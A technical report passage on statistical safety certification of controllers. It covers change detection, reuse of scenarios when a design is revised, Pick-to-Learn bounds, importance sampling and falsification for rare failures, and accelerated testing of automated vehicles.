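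Controlling the average very tightly can make individual steps worse. A perfectly calibrated planner with a 5 percent error rate makes 500 errors in 10,000 steps, give or take about 22. A rule that permits much less variation has to enlarge or shrink its regions just to offset earlier luck. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that when the data don't drift, keeping the average within a distance of order 1/√T of its target need not slow convergence to the right error rate at each step. Shrinking that distance at any faster rate must slow this convergence. With a constant γ, the regions keep fluctuating forever, even on independent data from one fixed distribution.

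### Detecting a rise in failures

Teams can also leave the controller unchanged and watch for a rise in failures. CUSUM, a standard monitoring method, does this with a running score. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 5 percent, it adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 for each failure, subtracts about 0.04 for each success and never lets the score fall below zero. Raising an alarm when the score reaches 11.5 keeps false alarms at least 100,000 uses apart on average. After a real rise, the number of uses before the alarm is roughly 11.5 divided by the score's average gain per use at the new failure rate.

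| Rise in failure rate | Uses before the alarm | Failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,940 | 59 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 | 14 |
| 1% to 20% | 27 | 5 |
| 0.1% to 0.5% | 2,840 | 14 |

Detecting a fivefold rise takes about 14 failures at either starting level. That may be acceptable if a failure means a dropped parcel, but if it means an injured pedestrian, monitoring failures does not protect the people who meet the robot before the alarm.

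A larger fleet shortens the time to detect the change, but it doesn't reduce the number of failures before detection. At 1,000 trips a day, the 280 trips needed take less than seven hours. On a test track with 28 runs a day, they would take ten days. If the fleet kept operating during that time, the public would be exposed to about 500 failures, so testing on the track protects people only if the fleet stops operating until the results are in.

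Near misses give earlier warning than failures if both become more common together. If the share of trips with less than 20 cm of clearance rises from 10 to 30 percent while failures rise from 1 to 5 percent, an equally strict test on near misses needs about 75 trips, during which about four failures occur. Measuring the conditions directly can be faster still. A robot with a reliable floor-moisture sensor can stop before it first fails on a wet floor, but the sensor won't help if the new danger is a dry coating with less grip.

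## Reusing scenarios when a design is revised

Teams revise most controllers before putting them into service. A team solves the scenario program, finds the controller sluggish or expensive, changes the cost function, the network or a constraint, and solves again on the same N scenarios. The scenarios are still independent draws from P, which here does not depend on the controller. But the theorem assumes that the team fixed the program before drawing the sample, and the revised program depends on that sample.

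The certified ε can then be badly wrong. Suppose a company sets a robot's rated load to the weight of the heaviest of 270 recorded parcels. The program has one variable, so V is at most 0.05 with β = 10⁻⁶. The company wants a lower load, so an engineer looks up the heaviest parcel's length, width and height to the millimetre and adds a rule that sends parcels of exactly that size to a human worker. Solving again sets the load to the weight of the second-heaviest parcel. The engineer does this 26 times.

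The final program still has one variable and all 270 parcels satisfy it, so the formula still gives 0.05. But hardly any future parcel will have one of those 26 exact sizes, so the robot fails on practically every parcel heavier than the 27th-heaviest on record. Such parcels make up on average 27/271, or 10 percent, of new parcels, and V exceeds 0.05 with probability 99.94 percent.

### Designs listed in advance

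The repair requires relatively few extra scenarios if the team lists all h designs before it sees the data. The probability that at least one of h certificates is false is at most the sum of the individual probabilities (the union bound), so the team certifies each design at β/h. In the running example, with 10 parameters and ε = 0.05, a list of 1,000 designs raises the number of scenarios needed from 953 to 1,229, and a list of a million raises it to 1,506. With 1,000 designs, the team can instead keep the 953 scenarios and accept an ε of 0.064.

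The certificates for all the designs on the list hold simultaneously, so the team can use the same data to choose a design. The list might combine ten penalty weights, ten planning horizons and ten speed limits.

### When each revision depends on the last result

The engineer with the parcels has to count every program they might have written, not just the 27 they solved, because other parcels would have led to other exceptions. Multiplying 10⁻⁶ by 27 gives a tiny number, but the number of possible programs is enormous.

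*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) counts the possible histories instead. If everything the team learned from the data before its final revision fits into k bits, the data could have led the team to at most 2ᵏ different programs, and β rises to at most 2ᵏβ. Blum and Hardt's method for running competition leaderboards, described in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), uses the same kind of count.

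In the running example, each bit of information a team has seen raises the number of scenarios needed by about 28. A team that has seen only ten pass-or-fail results needs 1,230 scenarios, about as many as for a fixed list of 1,000 designs. The engineer learned far more, because if each side of a parcel can measure anything up to a metre, three measurements contain about 30 bits and 26 such sets contain about 780. By this count, restoring the 5 percent guarantee takes about 10,800 parcels. Someone who studies plots of failed runs may take in many thousands of bits, so the count is useful only when the feedback is coarse.

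### Fresh scenarios for every round

Fresh scenarios remove the dependence. Whatever led the team to revise the program, the new sample had no part in it, and the theorem applies again. If the team wants every round's certificate to be correct, it still has to share β among the rounds, and it may not know how many there will be. A common schedule gives round k the confidence parameter

$$\beta_k = \frac{6\beta}{\pi^2k^2},$$

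which adds up to β over infinitely many rounds because the sum of 1/k² is π²/6. The running example then needs 973 scenarios in the first round and 1,157 in the tenth, or about 10,900 over ten rounds.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use this schedule to tune controllers by experiment. Bayesian optimization picks each experiment using a statistical model fitted to the earlier ones. Before each experiment, their algorithm draws fresh values from a model of the measurement noise and takes the largest as a bound on the error. The schedule controls β, but the risk level still accumulates across experiments. If each bound has a 1 percent chance of being too low, the chance that at least one of 50 is too low can reach 39 percent. The proof needs all the bounds to hold at once because the confidence intervals combine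 all the measurements so far. This requires a much smaller risk level than the one they state.

Fresh data can also be used to test each design. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) describes an algorithm that solves the program on a small design sample, then tests the solution on a separate validation sample. If the solution satisfies every validation scenario, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it repeats the process with a new validation sample and a new, larger design sample. The last round uses a full-size design sample and needs no validation, because the ordinary theorem covers it.

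With at most ten rounds, the running example starts with 67 design scenarios and 323 for validation. If the first design passes, the algorithm has used 390 scenarios, compared with 643 for a single program under the exact formula. If it goes through all ten rounds, it uses about 6,600. The algorithm is likely to stop early only if a design's V is well below 1/323, which is realistic only when few scenarios determine the design. If ten scenarios always determine it, even the ninth design passes its test only about 1 percent of the time. The method mainly saves computation, because testing a candidate is much easier than solving a large program.

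Chamanbaz and colleagues rule out reusing samples between rounds. This rule is essential for validation samples. It matters less for design samples in earlier rounds, because a fresh validation sample gives a sound test of any controller, however the team arrived at it. A team could therefore add failed validation scenarios to the next design sample, provided the final round either ends with a validation or uses only new scenarios. Scenarios from a deliberate search for failures could also go into the earlier design samples, but not into the validation sample, because they aren't drawn from P.

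### When a whole procedure counts as one decision

The same scenarios can sometimes be used for every revision. *On the computational complexity and generalization properties of multi-stage and recursive scenario programs* (Kariotoglou, Margellos and Lygeros, 2014) covers sequences of convex programs in which each depends on the previous one's solution. An example is a method that alternates between improving a controller with a stability certificate held fixed and improving the certificate with the controller held fixed. All the programs can use the same scenarios if the designer fixes the number of programs beforehand and adds up their dimensions.

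When five programs with 10 variables each reuse the same scenarios, they count as one program with 50 variables, which requires 2,553 scenarios. This is because at most 10 scenarios determine each solution given the previous one, so 50 are enough to reproduce the whole sequence. With fresh samples for each program, the simple formula requires 25,425 scenarios in total, because the theorem covers the constraints of all five stages and the designer must divide both ε and β among them. A team that will use only the last controller doesn't need to divide ε.

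The same idea works for more general procedures. We treat the whole sequence of solving, inspecting and revising as one rule that turns a list of scenarios into a final decision. The complexity bound then applies if the rule meets the same three conditions as an ordinary scenario program. Carè and colleagues call these permutation invariance (the order of the scenarios doesn't matter), confirmation under appropriateness (adding scenarios that the decision satisfies doesn't change it) and responsiveness to inappropriateness (adding scenarios that the decision violates changes it).

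The engineer's procedure meets these conditions if "make 26 exceptions, then solve" was the rule from the start. A new parcel below the rated load changes nothing, while a heavier one changes the exceptions or the load. The engineer's mistake was reporting a complexity of 1. Reproducing the design takes 27 parcels, 26 for the exceptions and one for the load, so the complexity is 27 and the bound is 0.23 instead of 0.05. Bringing the bound back to 0.05 would take about 1,320 parcels, far fewer than the 10,800 needed when counting bits.

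Many common practices violate the second condition. A team that picks a penalty weight by the average cost over all 953 scenarios may pick a different weight when one more scenario is added, even if the controller handles that scenario perfectly. An unwritten rule is worse, because nobody can work out what the engineer would have done with other data.

### Pick-to-Learn

Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, found a way to give almost any training method a small, countable set of decisive scenarios. The algorithm starts with an initial controller and an empty training set T, and then repeats three steps:

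1. Test the current controller on every scenario outside T, and stop if it satisfies them all.
2. Otherwise, move the scenario it handles worst into T.
3. Train a new controller on T.

The bound depends on the size of T through the complexity formula given earlier. With 953 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, a neural network that has trained on 15 of them and satisfies the other 938 has a certified V of at most 0.05, however many weights it has. If training needs 50 scenarios, the bound is 0.103.

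The proof starts by deleting some of the scenarios that never entered T. The worst case at each step is still there, so the algorithm makes the same choices in the same order, trains the same controllers and stops at the same point. If a new scenario violates the final controller, the algorithm cannot stop where it did, so T changes. The probability that a new scenario changes T is therefore at least V, and *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023) bounds that probability.

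Pick-to-Learn does not quite meet the second condition. The final controller may succeed on a new scenario that would have been the worst case at an earlier step. Such a scenario changes T without being a failure, but the bound still counts it. Paccagnan and colleagues identify this as the method's only source of conservatism, and a good initial controller reduces it.

On handwritten digits, with 1,000 images for each network and a confidence parameter of 0.035, Pick-to-Learn gave an average bound on the error rate of 14.3 percent, and the error rate on separate images was 7.2 percent. Holding back some images for testing gave a tighter bound, 12.9 percent, but a slightly worse network, with 7.9 percent errors. Pick-to-Learn took two minutes per network, and the hold-out method took five seconds. In a regression problem with 200 data points, Pick-to-Learn gave a bound of 17.2 percent and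 an actual failure rate of 6.4 percent, compared with 25.0 and 17.3 percent for the hold-out method.

Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) turned to control problems in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*. For a drone that has to reach a target in gusty wind, they used 50 recorded disturbance sequences to certify an average success probability above 64 percent. A standard method that first builds a guaranteed model of the drone certified 38 percent from the same data. They also used 2,000 runs to estimate where an oscillator would end up. The average bound on the probability of landing outside the estimated region was 3.4 percent, and a typical region had an area of 0.36, compared with 0.41 for conformal prediction with the same bound. They let conformal prediction use the best of nine ways to split the data, and note that nine attempts at a confidence parameter of 0.01 reduce the overall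 confidence to only 91 percent.

*Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) points out that the original bound requires that no errors remain outside T. The 2025 version drops this requirement and adds the number of remaining failures to the size of T. The designer can also certify every possible stopping point at once, which multiplies β by N, and choose among them after seeing the results. With 953 scenarios, each certificate needs a β of about 10⁻⁹ for the overall β to be 10⁻⁶.

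This leaves some room for revision. The training step can include a search over network sizes or learning rates, as long as it uses only the scenarios in T. If the result is disappointing, Paccagnan and colleagues suggest trying another training method and multiplying β by the number of attempts. This correction is valid if the team chose the alternatives beforehand. If it devised the second method after studying where the first one failed, the number of attempts is too small a multiplier, for the same reason as with the parcels.

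### Certifying a property after the design

A team may not want to change the controller at all, only to know whether it also has some property that the design did not enforce. Carè and colleagues showed in February 2026 that the design scenarios can answer this too. The original procedure must meet the three conditions for its own constraint, but it need not meet them for the new property. We count the decisive scenarios, add every other sampled scenario in which the controller lacks the new property, and put the total s⁺ into the complexity bound:

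$$P^N\{V''(x^*) \le \varepsilon(s^+)\} \ge 1-\beta,$$

where V″ is the probability that a new scenario violates the new property.

The proof pairs the decision with a count of the sampled scenarios that violate the property. A new scenario that violates the property raises the count, so the combined decision changes exactly when the third condition requires it to. A scenario that satisfies both the original constraint and the new property changes neither the original decision nor the count.

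The first example is a controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft with seven uncertain parameters. Designing it from 2,000 scenarios gave an upper limit of 12.04 on its cost. Four scenarios were decisive, so with β = 10⁻⁷ a new aircraft breaks the design constraint with probability at most 1.53 percent. The next question was how often the cost would exceed 9.63, which is 80 percent of the limit. A stricter version of the constraint, which guarantees this lower cost, failed in 71 of the scenarios. Adding the four decisive scenarios brings the count to 75, so the probability that the cost exceeds 9.63 is at most 6.94 percent, again with β = 10⁻⁷.

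The second example balances a pendulum of uncertain mass, length and friction. Disturbances had to die out fast enough and without too much oscillation, but this requirement is awkward to optimize directly. Carè and colleagues optimized a simpler substitute on 2,000 scenarios and certified it with a bound of 1.64 percent at β = 10⁻⁵. Checking the real requirement raised the count from 8 to 199 and the bound to 13.91 percent. Allowing disturbances about 75 percent longer to die out reduced the count to 14 and the bound to 2.17 percent.

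The property has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise a team could choose the property "this scenario is one of the 2,000 in the sample". No sampled scenario violates that property, so the aircraft bound would stay at 1.53 percent even though almost every new aircraft violates it. The property may still refer to the finished design. The rule "80 percent of whatever limit the design achieves" is allowed because it did not come from the data, even though the cost limit of 9.63 did. A team that wants to choose a property later can list h properties in advance and accept hβ in place of β. Carè and colleagues did this with 100 cost thresholds, using a β of 10⁻⁷ for each, and bounded the entire distribution of costs with an overall β of 10⁻⁵.

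### A holdout set for many revisions

Teams that can't write down their revision rule may still be able to set scenarios aside for testing. A single test on those scenarios is sound, but a team that adjusts the controller after each test gradually fits it to them too. Dwork and colleagues slow this down by limiting what the team learns from each test.

Their SparseValidate method answers only yes or no, and it works best when nearly all the answers are the same, because the team then learns very little from them. Suppose a team submits up to 1,000 controllers one after another, is told only whether each one passed every holdout scenario, and has to stop at the fourth rejection. Counting every history that could lead to a submission gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ possible controllers. A holdout of 747 scenarios is enough to guarantee, with β = 10⁻⁶, that every accepted controller has a V of at most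 0.05. A single controller needs 270 scenarios, and the same argument requires 13,783 if there is no limit on rejections.

Dwork and colleagues' other method, Thresholdout, checks averages such as a failure rate. If the averages on the training and holdout data are close, the team learns only that they are close. If they differ, the team receives a figure with noise deliberately added. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the holdout size n, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only in proportion to n². The guarantee holds only to within a tolerance, and halving that tolerance takes roughly four times as much data, so the method is poorly suited to certifying very low failure rates.

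Better algorithms are unlikely to remove the limit altogether. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an opponent who knows the true distribution and chooses each question based on previous answers. An engineering team is not such an opponent, so a holdout may well last longer in practice, but this isn't guaranteed, and the team will eventually need new scenarios.

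## Rare failures, importance sampling and falsification

A violation probability of 0.05 is far too high for machines that can kill. *Chance-constrained problems and rare events* (Barrera, Homem-de-Mello and colleagues, 2014) cites limits of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures in aviation and about 10⁻⁴ in structural engineering. Plain sampling becomes impractical well before the aviation limit. Certifying a fixed controller at ε = 10⁻⁶ with β = 10⁻⁶ takes about 13.8 million tests without a failure, or 26 years of continuous testing at one minute per test. A plan that allows one failure needs 16.7 million tests, and designing a controller with 10 parameters to the same level takes 47.6 million scenarios by the simple formula.

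Barrera and colleagues show that forbidding failure altogether can produce a very different design from allowing a one-in-a-million chance of failure, especially when the uncertain quantities have long tails. If gust strength follows a normal distribution, for example, no design of finite strength can withstand every possible gust.

Engineers therefore sample dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, or search for failures directly. Of these two methods, only oversampling can still yield a failure rate, provided the engineers know how much they distorted the frequencies.

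### Reweighting tilted samples

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a distribution Q that favours failures and corrects for this with the density ratio w = dP/dQ. The violation probability under P is

$$V(x) = E_Q\big[w(\delta)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x,\delta)>0\}\big],$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 for a failing scenario and 0 otherwise. To estimate V, we draw n scenarios from Q, add up the weights of those that fail and divide by n. The estimate is correct on average provided that Q can produce every failing scenario that P can.

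Suppose a drone fails when a gust exceeds 4.753, and gust strength δ has a standard normal distribution under P. The failure probability V is then 10⁻⁶. Let Q be the same distribution with its mean shifted to a = 4.753, so that half the draws fail. The weight of a draw is exp(a²/2 − aδ), which is 0.0000124 at the limit and smaller beyond it. The variance per draw is 5.4 × 10⁻¹², about 186,000 times smaller than the 10⁻⁶ of plain sampling. Estimating V with a standard error of 10 percent therefore takes about 540 draws instead of 100 million.

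These draws can also support a certificate. Each contributes between 0 and 0.0000124, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, applies. After 1,063 draws, V exceeds the estimate by more than 10⁻⁶ with probability at most 10⁻⁶. The certified value is typically about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need 6.9 million tests without a failure to certify the same value.

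### When Q misses a failure region

That certificate depends on knowing that the drone fails only in strong positive gusts. Suppose it also fails when the gust is below −4. The true failure probability is then 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, but a draw from Q falls below −4 with probability about 10⁻¹⁸. With 10,000 draws, the engineers will almost certainly see none of these negative-gust failures. They will then estimate V at about 10⁻⁶ with a standard error of 2 percent, and the sample will give them no sign that the estimate is 33 times too low.

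The method is still unbiased because a draw below −4 would have a weight of at least 10¹³. One such draw among a million would push the estimated probability above ten million. Averaged over all possible samples, these huge estimates offset the low ones, but they are too rare to appear in practice.

A common safeguard is a defensive mixture, which takes a share of the draws, say 10 percent, from P itself, so that no weight can exceed 10. In the drone example, however, only about one draw in 316,000 falls below −4. To rule out overlooked failures with a total probability above 10⁻⁶, at β = 10⁻⁶, the share drawn from P must again contain 13.8 million scenarios. Importance sampling therefore reduces the number of scenarios needed for a certificate only when engineers can prove where failures may lie. Without such a proof, it can precisely estimate the probability of the failures they already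 suspect.

### Designing with tilted scenarios

When we estimate the risk of one finished controller, Q only has to suit that controller. A design program compares many controllers, which fail in different scenarios. If Q rarely samples one candidate's failures, that candidate looks safe, and the optimizer may well choose it for that reason.

The density-ratio transfer removes this danger. If the ratio of P to Q is at most c, solving the program under Q to level ε/c gives level ε under P. But a bound over all scenarios does not reduce the number of samples needed. Both distributions have total probability 1, so c is at least 1, and ε/c is at least as strict a target as ε.

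The saving comes from applying the bound only where failures can occur. Suppose engineers can prove that every failure of every candidate controller lies in a set C that has probability 10⁻⁵ under P. They draw scenarios from P restricted to C, which makes each scenario in C 100,000 times more likely. The ratio c is then 10⁻⁵ on C, so the program only has to meet a level of 0.1 under the restricted distribution to reach ε = 10⁻⁶ under P. With 10 parameters and β = 10⁻⁶, this takes 477 scenarios instead of 47.6 million.

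In *Efficient Scenario Generation for Heavy-tailed Chance Constrained Optimization*, Blanchet, Zhang and Zwart (2020) construct such sets for heavy-tailed uncertainty. They first find a set of decisions that contains every acceptable one, then a set C that contains every scenario in which any of those decisions fails. The number of scenarios stays bounded as ε shrinks if the probability of C is at most a constant times ε.

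Heavy tails make this possible because the probability of an event falls only as a power of its size. If a loss exceeds l with probability 1/l, a loss above half the critical value is only twice as likely as a failure. For the drone's normal distribution, halving the limit from 4.75 to 2.38 multiplies the probability by about 8,700, so a crude choice of C would lose most of the saving.

In one example, 15 insurance firms owe each other money, and a rescue fund has to prevent bankruptcies with probability 0.999. Here C is the event that at least one firm's loss exceeds a level that it has only a 0.001 probability of exceeding, so C has probability at most 0.015. Using the older formula of Calafiore and Campi for both methods, Blanchet and colleagues needed about 2,000 scenarios, compared with more than 200,000 for the ordinary program. The simple formula used in this report gives 796 and 53,026,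 which preserves most of the gain. In 1,000 repetitions, every solution from either method met the limit, and the new method's solutions were cheaper.

The scenarios were produced by drawing from P and discarding every draw outside C. This still requires on the order of 1/ε draws, but checking whether a draw lies in C takes much less computation than adding it to an optimization program.

According to Blanchet and colleagues, Nemirovski and Shapiro's *Scenario Approximations of Chance Constraints* (2004) reduced the number of scenarios needed to the order of log(1/ε) for light-tailed distributions. The result requires tails that fall at least exponentially and a constraint that is affine (linear plus a constant) in the decision for each scenario and in the scenario for each decision.

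A single linear constraint with normally distributed uncertainty shows why so few scenarios can be enough. A failure probability of 0.1 corresponds to a safety margin of 1.28 standard deviations, and 10⁻⁶ to one of 4.75. The ratio of these margins is 3.71. If we multiply every random deviation by 3.71, a design that fails with probability at most 0.1 under the enlarged deviations fails with probability at most 10⁻⁶ under the original distribution. Finding such a design again takes 477 scenarios for 10 parameters, but the result is more cautious than necessary. If ten scenarios determine the solution, it typically fails in about 2 percent of the enlarged scenarios, which corresponds to a margin of about 7.5 original standard deviations instead of the necessary 4.75. Blanchet and colleagues note that the earlier work does not guarantee how close the objective value comes to the optimum.

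*Importance sampling approach to chance-constrained DC optimal power flow* (2021) applies tilted scenarios to electricity grids with normally distributed fluctuations. It draws all its scenarios from outside an inner region and proves a sample-size bound that depends on that region's probability.

### Weighted constraints and their limits

Barrera and colleagues estimate each decision's violation probability by importance sampling and require the estimate to stay below the limit, instead of enforcing every sampled constraint. A single sampling distribution Q then has to reduce the variance for many decisions at once. They prove that if the weight of a failing scenario never exceeds s for any decision considered, the variance is at most s times that of plain sampling. Excluding clearly unsafe decisions beforehand helps, because a rough estimate is enough to reject them and a Q that also suited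 them would be worse for the others.

One test of importance sampling used a ring-shaped communication network with seven nodes, where each connection was active with probability 0.1. The aim was to install as little capacity as possible while keeping the probability of an overload on each link below 10⁻⁶. The true minimum was 68 units. Plain sampling with 1,000 scenarios gave an average capacity of only 48.1 units. Importance sampling gave an average of 67.65 with just 50 scenarios, using a distribution that made connections active two-thirds of the time and weights adapted to each decision.

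This is a good approximation but not a certificate. Only 28 of the 100 runs returned the true optimum, and Barrera and colleagues report that many runs installed less than the minimum capacity, which necessarily violates the limit. Their theorem guarantees convergence as the sample grows but gives no confidence level for 50 scenarios. The adapted weights also made the optimization program much larger, and some versions with nine nodes ran out of memory. Tong, Subramanyam and Rao describe the same difficulty in *Optimization under rare chance constraints* (2020), where each remaining sample still adds variables and constraints.

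### Searching for failures

Falsification uses an optimizer to look for a scenario in which a given controller fails, usually by minimizing the safety margin. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning agent chooses disturbances step by step and receives a higher reward for failures that are more likely under P.

The number of failures a search finds does not estimate the probability of failure. A search may return 500 collisions that are tiny variations of one event with a probability of 10⁻¹², or a single collision of a kind that happens on 1 percent of trips. Even if engineers can compute the probability density of one failing trajectory, they don't know how many other trajectories fail.

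A search that finds no failures doesn't bound the failure rate either. Suppose a robot carries payloads spread evenly between 2 and 4 kg, and its safety margin shrinks gradually as the payload grows. A software fault also makes it fail at every payload between 2.1 and 2.2 kg, with no sign of the fault in the margin at nearby payloads. An optimizer that moves toward smaller margins ends at 4 kg, where the robot narrowly succeeds, and so finds no failure, although the failure rate is 5 percent. A search that finds no failures can give a guarantee only if the method proves that it has covered every scenario.

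Finding one failure refutes the claim that a controller never fails, but refuting a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁶ also requires a lower bound on the actual rate. Suppose a search finds a collision during a left turn in heavy rain. Engineers define that condition, establish that it occurs on one trip in 10,000, and test the controller on 100 new scenarios sampled at random from it. If 30 fail, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the controller fails in at least about 22 percent of such scenarios. Failures in this condition alone then imply an overall failure rate of at least about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, 22 times the claimed value.

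Searching for failures before a final test on fresh draws also improves the chance of passing it, though it doesn't make the test shorter. A controller with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁷ has only a 25 percent chance of getting through 13.8 million draws without a failure. If a search helps the team reduce that rate to 10⁻⁸, the chance rises to 87 percent.

### Constraints found by search

Engineers can add the failures they find to a scenario program as extra constraints. The theorem holds unchanged if they set these constraints before drawing the scenarios, because the constraints only narrow the set of allowed decisions. In the running example, 953 scenarios are still enough for any number of extra constraints, as long as some decision satisfies them all.

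The theorem requires that adding a scenario the decision already satisfies leaves the decision unchanged. This condition no longer holds if the team solves the program, searches for a failure of the solution, adds it to the same scenarios and solves again. Suppose the heaviest recorded parcel weighs 9.9 kg, so the initial rated load is 9.9 kg, and the search returns a parcel 0.3 kg above the current rating. The final rating is then 10.2 kg. If the original data had also included a 10.0 kg parcel, which the final design already covers, the initial rating would have been 10.0 kg and the final rating 10.3 kg.

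The change is harmless here because a higher rating is always safer. With more parameters, adjusting the controller to meet a found constraint can make other failures more likely. For instance, a case that demands harder braking may lead to a design that skids more often.

The team can limit the damage by fixing the number of rounds beforehand and letting each search depend only on the current controller. The successive programs then count as one larger program, as in repeated redesign, so one search raises the number of scenarios required from 953 to 1,353, and five searches raise it to 2,953. It is simpler to finish all searches on an old sample, keep the resulting constraints, and draw 953 fresh scenarios for the last program.

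### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

In road traffic, crashes are very rare and situations vary hugely. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training the surrounding vehicles in a simulator. These vehicles drive naturally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre with a learned probability. The weight of the run reflects how much more likely the manoeuvre was in the simulation than in natural traffic. This weight is a product over all time steps, but most of its factors are 1 because most behaviour stays natural.

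Crashes are so rare that ordinary reinforcement learning had almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed every moment without danger from the training data and joined the remaining moments. In one comparison, this discarded 99.3 percent of the time steps.

On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to within 30 percent at a 90 percent confidence level took 190 million tests in natural traffic. It took 91,000 on average in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The method was validated with 234 million tests in natural traffic and 3.15 million in trained traffic. The raw crash rates were 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.21 × 10⁻³ per test, but after weighting they agreed within the precision of the estimates, as did the types of crash and the speeds at impact. Experiments with a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks needed 156 and 117 tests, compared with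 more than 20 million in natural traffic.

The experiments also produced a misleading Q in one version of the training, where the traffic being trained also collected the training data. The crash rate during training rose, which looked like progress, but the resulting test environment underestimated the vehicle's actual crash rate. Feng and colleagues could see this because they had results from natural traffic for comparison. A team that uses importance sampling because it cannot run those tests would lack that comparison and miss the error.

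They compared the method only with simulated traffic, so any error in how the simulator models rare events remains. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, add a calibration against real crashes in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They give simulated drivers human errors, such as overlooking a neighbouring vehicle, and adjust the frequency of each error until the mix of crash types resembles the records. In *Part II* (2026), they report 2.93 × 10⁻⁶ crashes per mile in the simulator and 3.00 × 10⁻⁶ in Michigan's records. This agreement supports the simulator's model of human drivers, though it is partly a result of the fitting. It does not test how an automated vehicle crashes.

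They used the simulator to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the human rate. An earlier test of its planning module in *TeraSim* (2025) gave 4.16 × 10⁻³. At such rates, importance sampling is hardly necessary, because plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. It becomes necessary for a vehicle as safe as a human driver, because producing 100 crashes would then take about 33 million miles. The tests also found that the system stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed.

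The method classifies manoeuvres as dangerous by estimating how likely a human driver would be to crash, so it does not oversample situations that a human would handle easily but the machine would not. Such situations still appear at their natural frequency, and finding them takes as many tests as it would with plain sampling. This may matter a great deal, because in a study that Liu and colleagues cite, over 90 percent of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

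They also test chosen cases in 14 driving tasks, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in. Autoware.Universe passed six tasks. It hit a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk in 79 percent of the 33 cases, but that percentage depends on which cases the testers chose, so it doesn't estimate a crash rate. Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to each pass by assuming a vehicle that handles one case will probably handle similar ones. In their cut-in example, they set the probability of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero. The robot that fails only between 2.1 and 2.2 kg would violate that assumption.

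### Generative models as samplers

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used generative models to produce failures. To estimate a failure probability from the generated scenarios, they must be able to compute the density of each one. This is possible with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that transform random numbers from a simple distribution into complicated samples through reversible steps, so a formula gives the density of every sample.

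*Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains several such samplers together and penalizes overlap between them, so that they spread out over separate failure regions. The method needs no failures to start from, and during training it mixes in draws from a broad distribution to find regions the samplers have missed. However, the final estimate uses only the trained samplers, so it can still miss a region that training never found.

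Diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic data in many small steps, do not provide a density as readily. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trained them to generate sensor errors that cause collisions. In one scenario, up to 21.34 percent of the generated errors caused a collision. The cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly refits a sampler to its most dangerous samples, found none. The diffusion model covered most of the known failures but missed a few with unusual sideways movements. The 21.34 percent measures the efficiency of the search, not how often the vehicle would crash.

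*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) connects the two approaches by showing that steering a diffusion model towards low safety scores amounts to importance sampling with a known tilt. The reference distribution is the one the model learned from data, so correct weights give the failure probability under that distribution. If the data contained no icy roads, the model may give them almost no probability, and reweighting cannot correct this.
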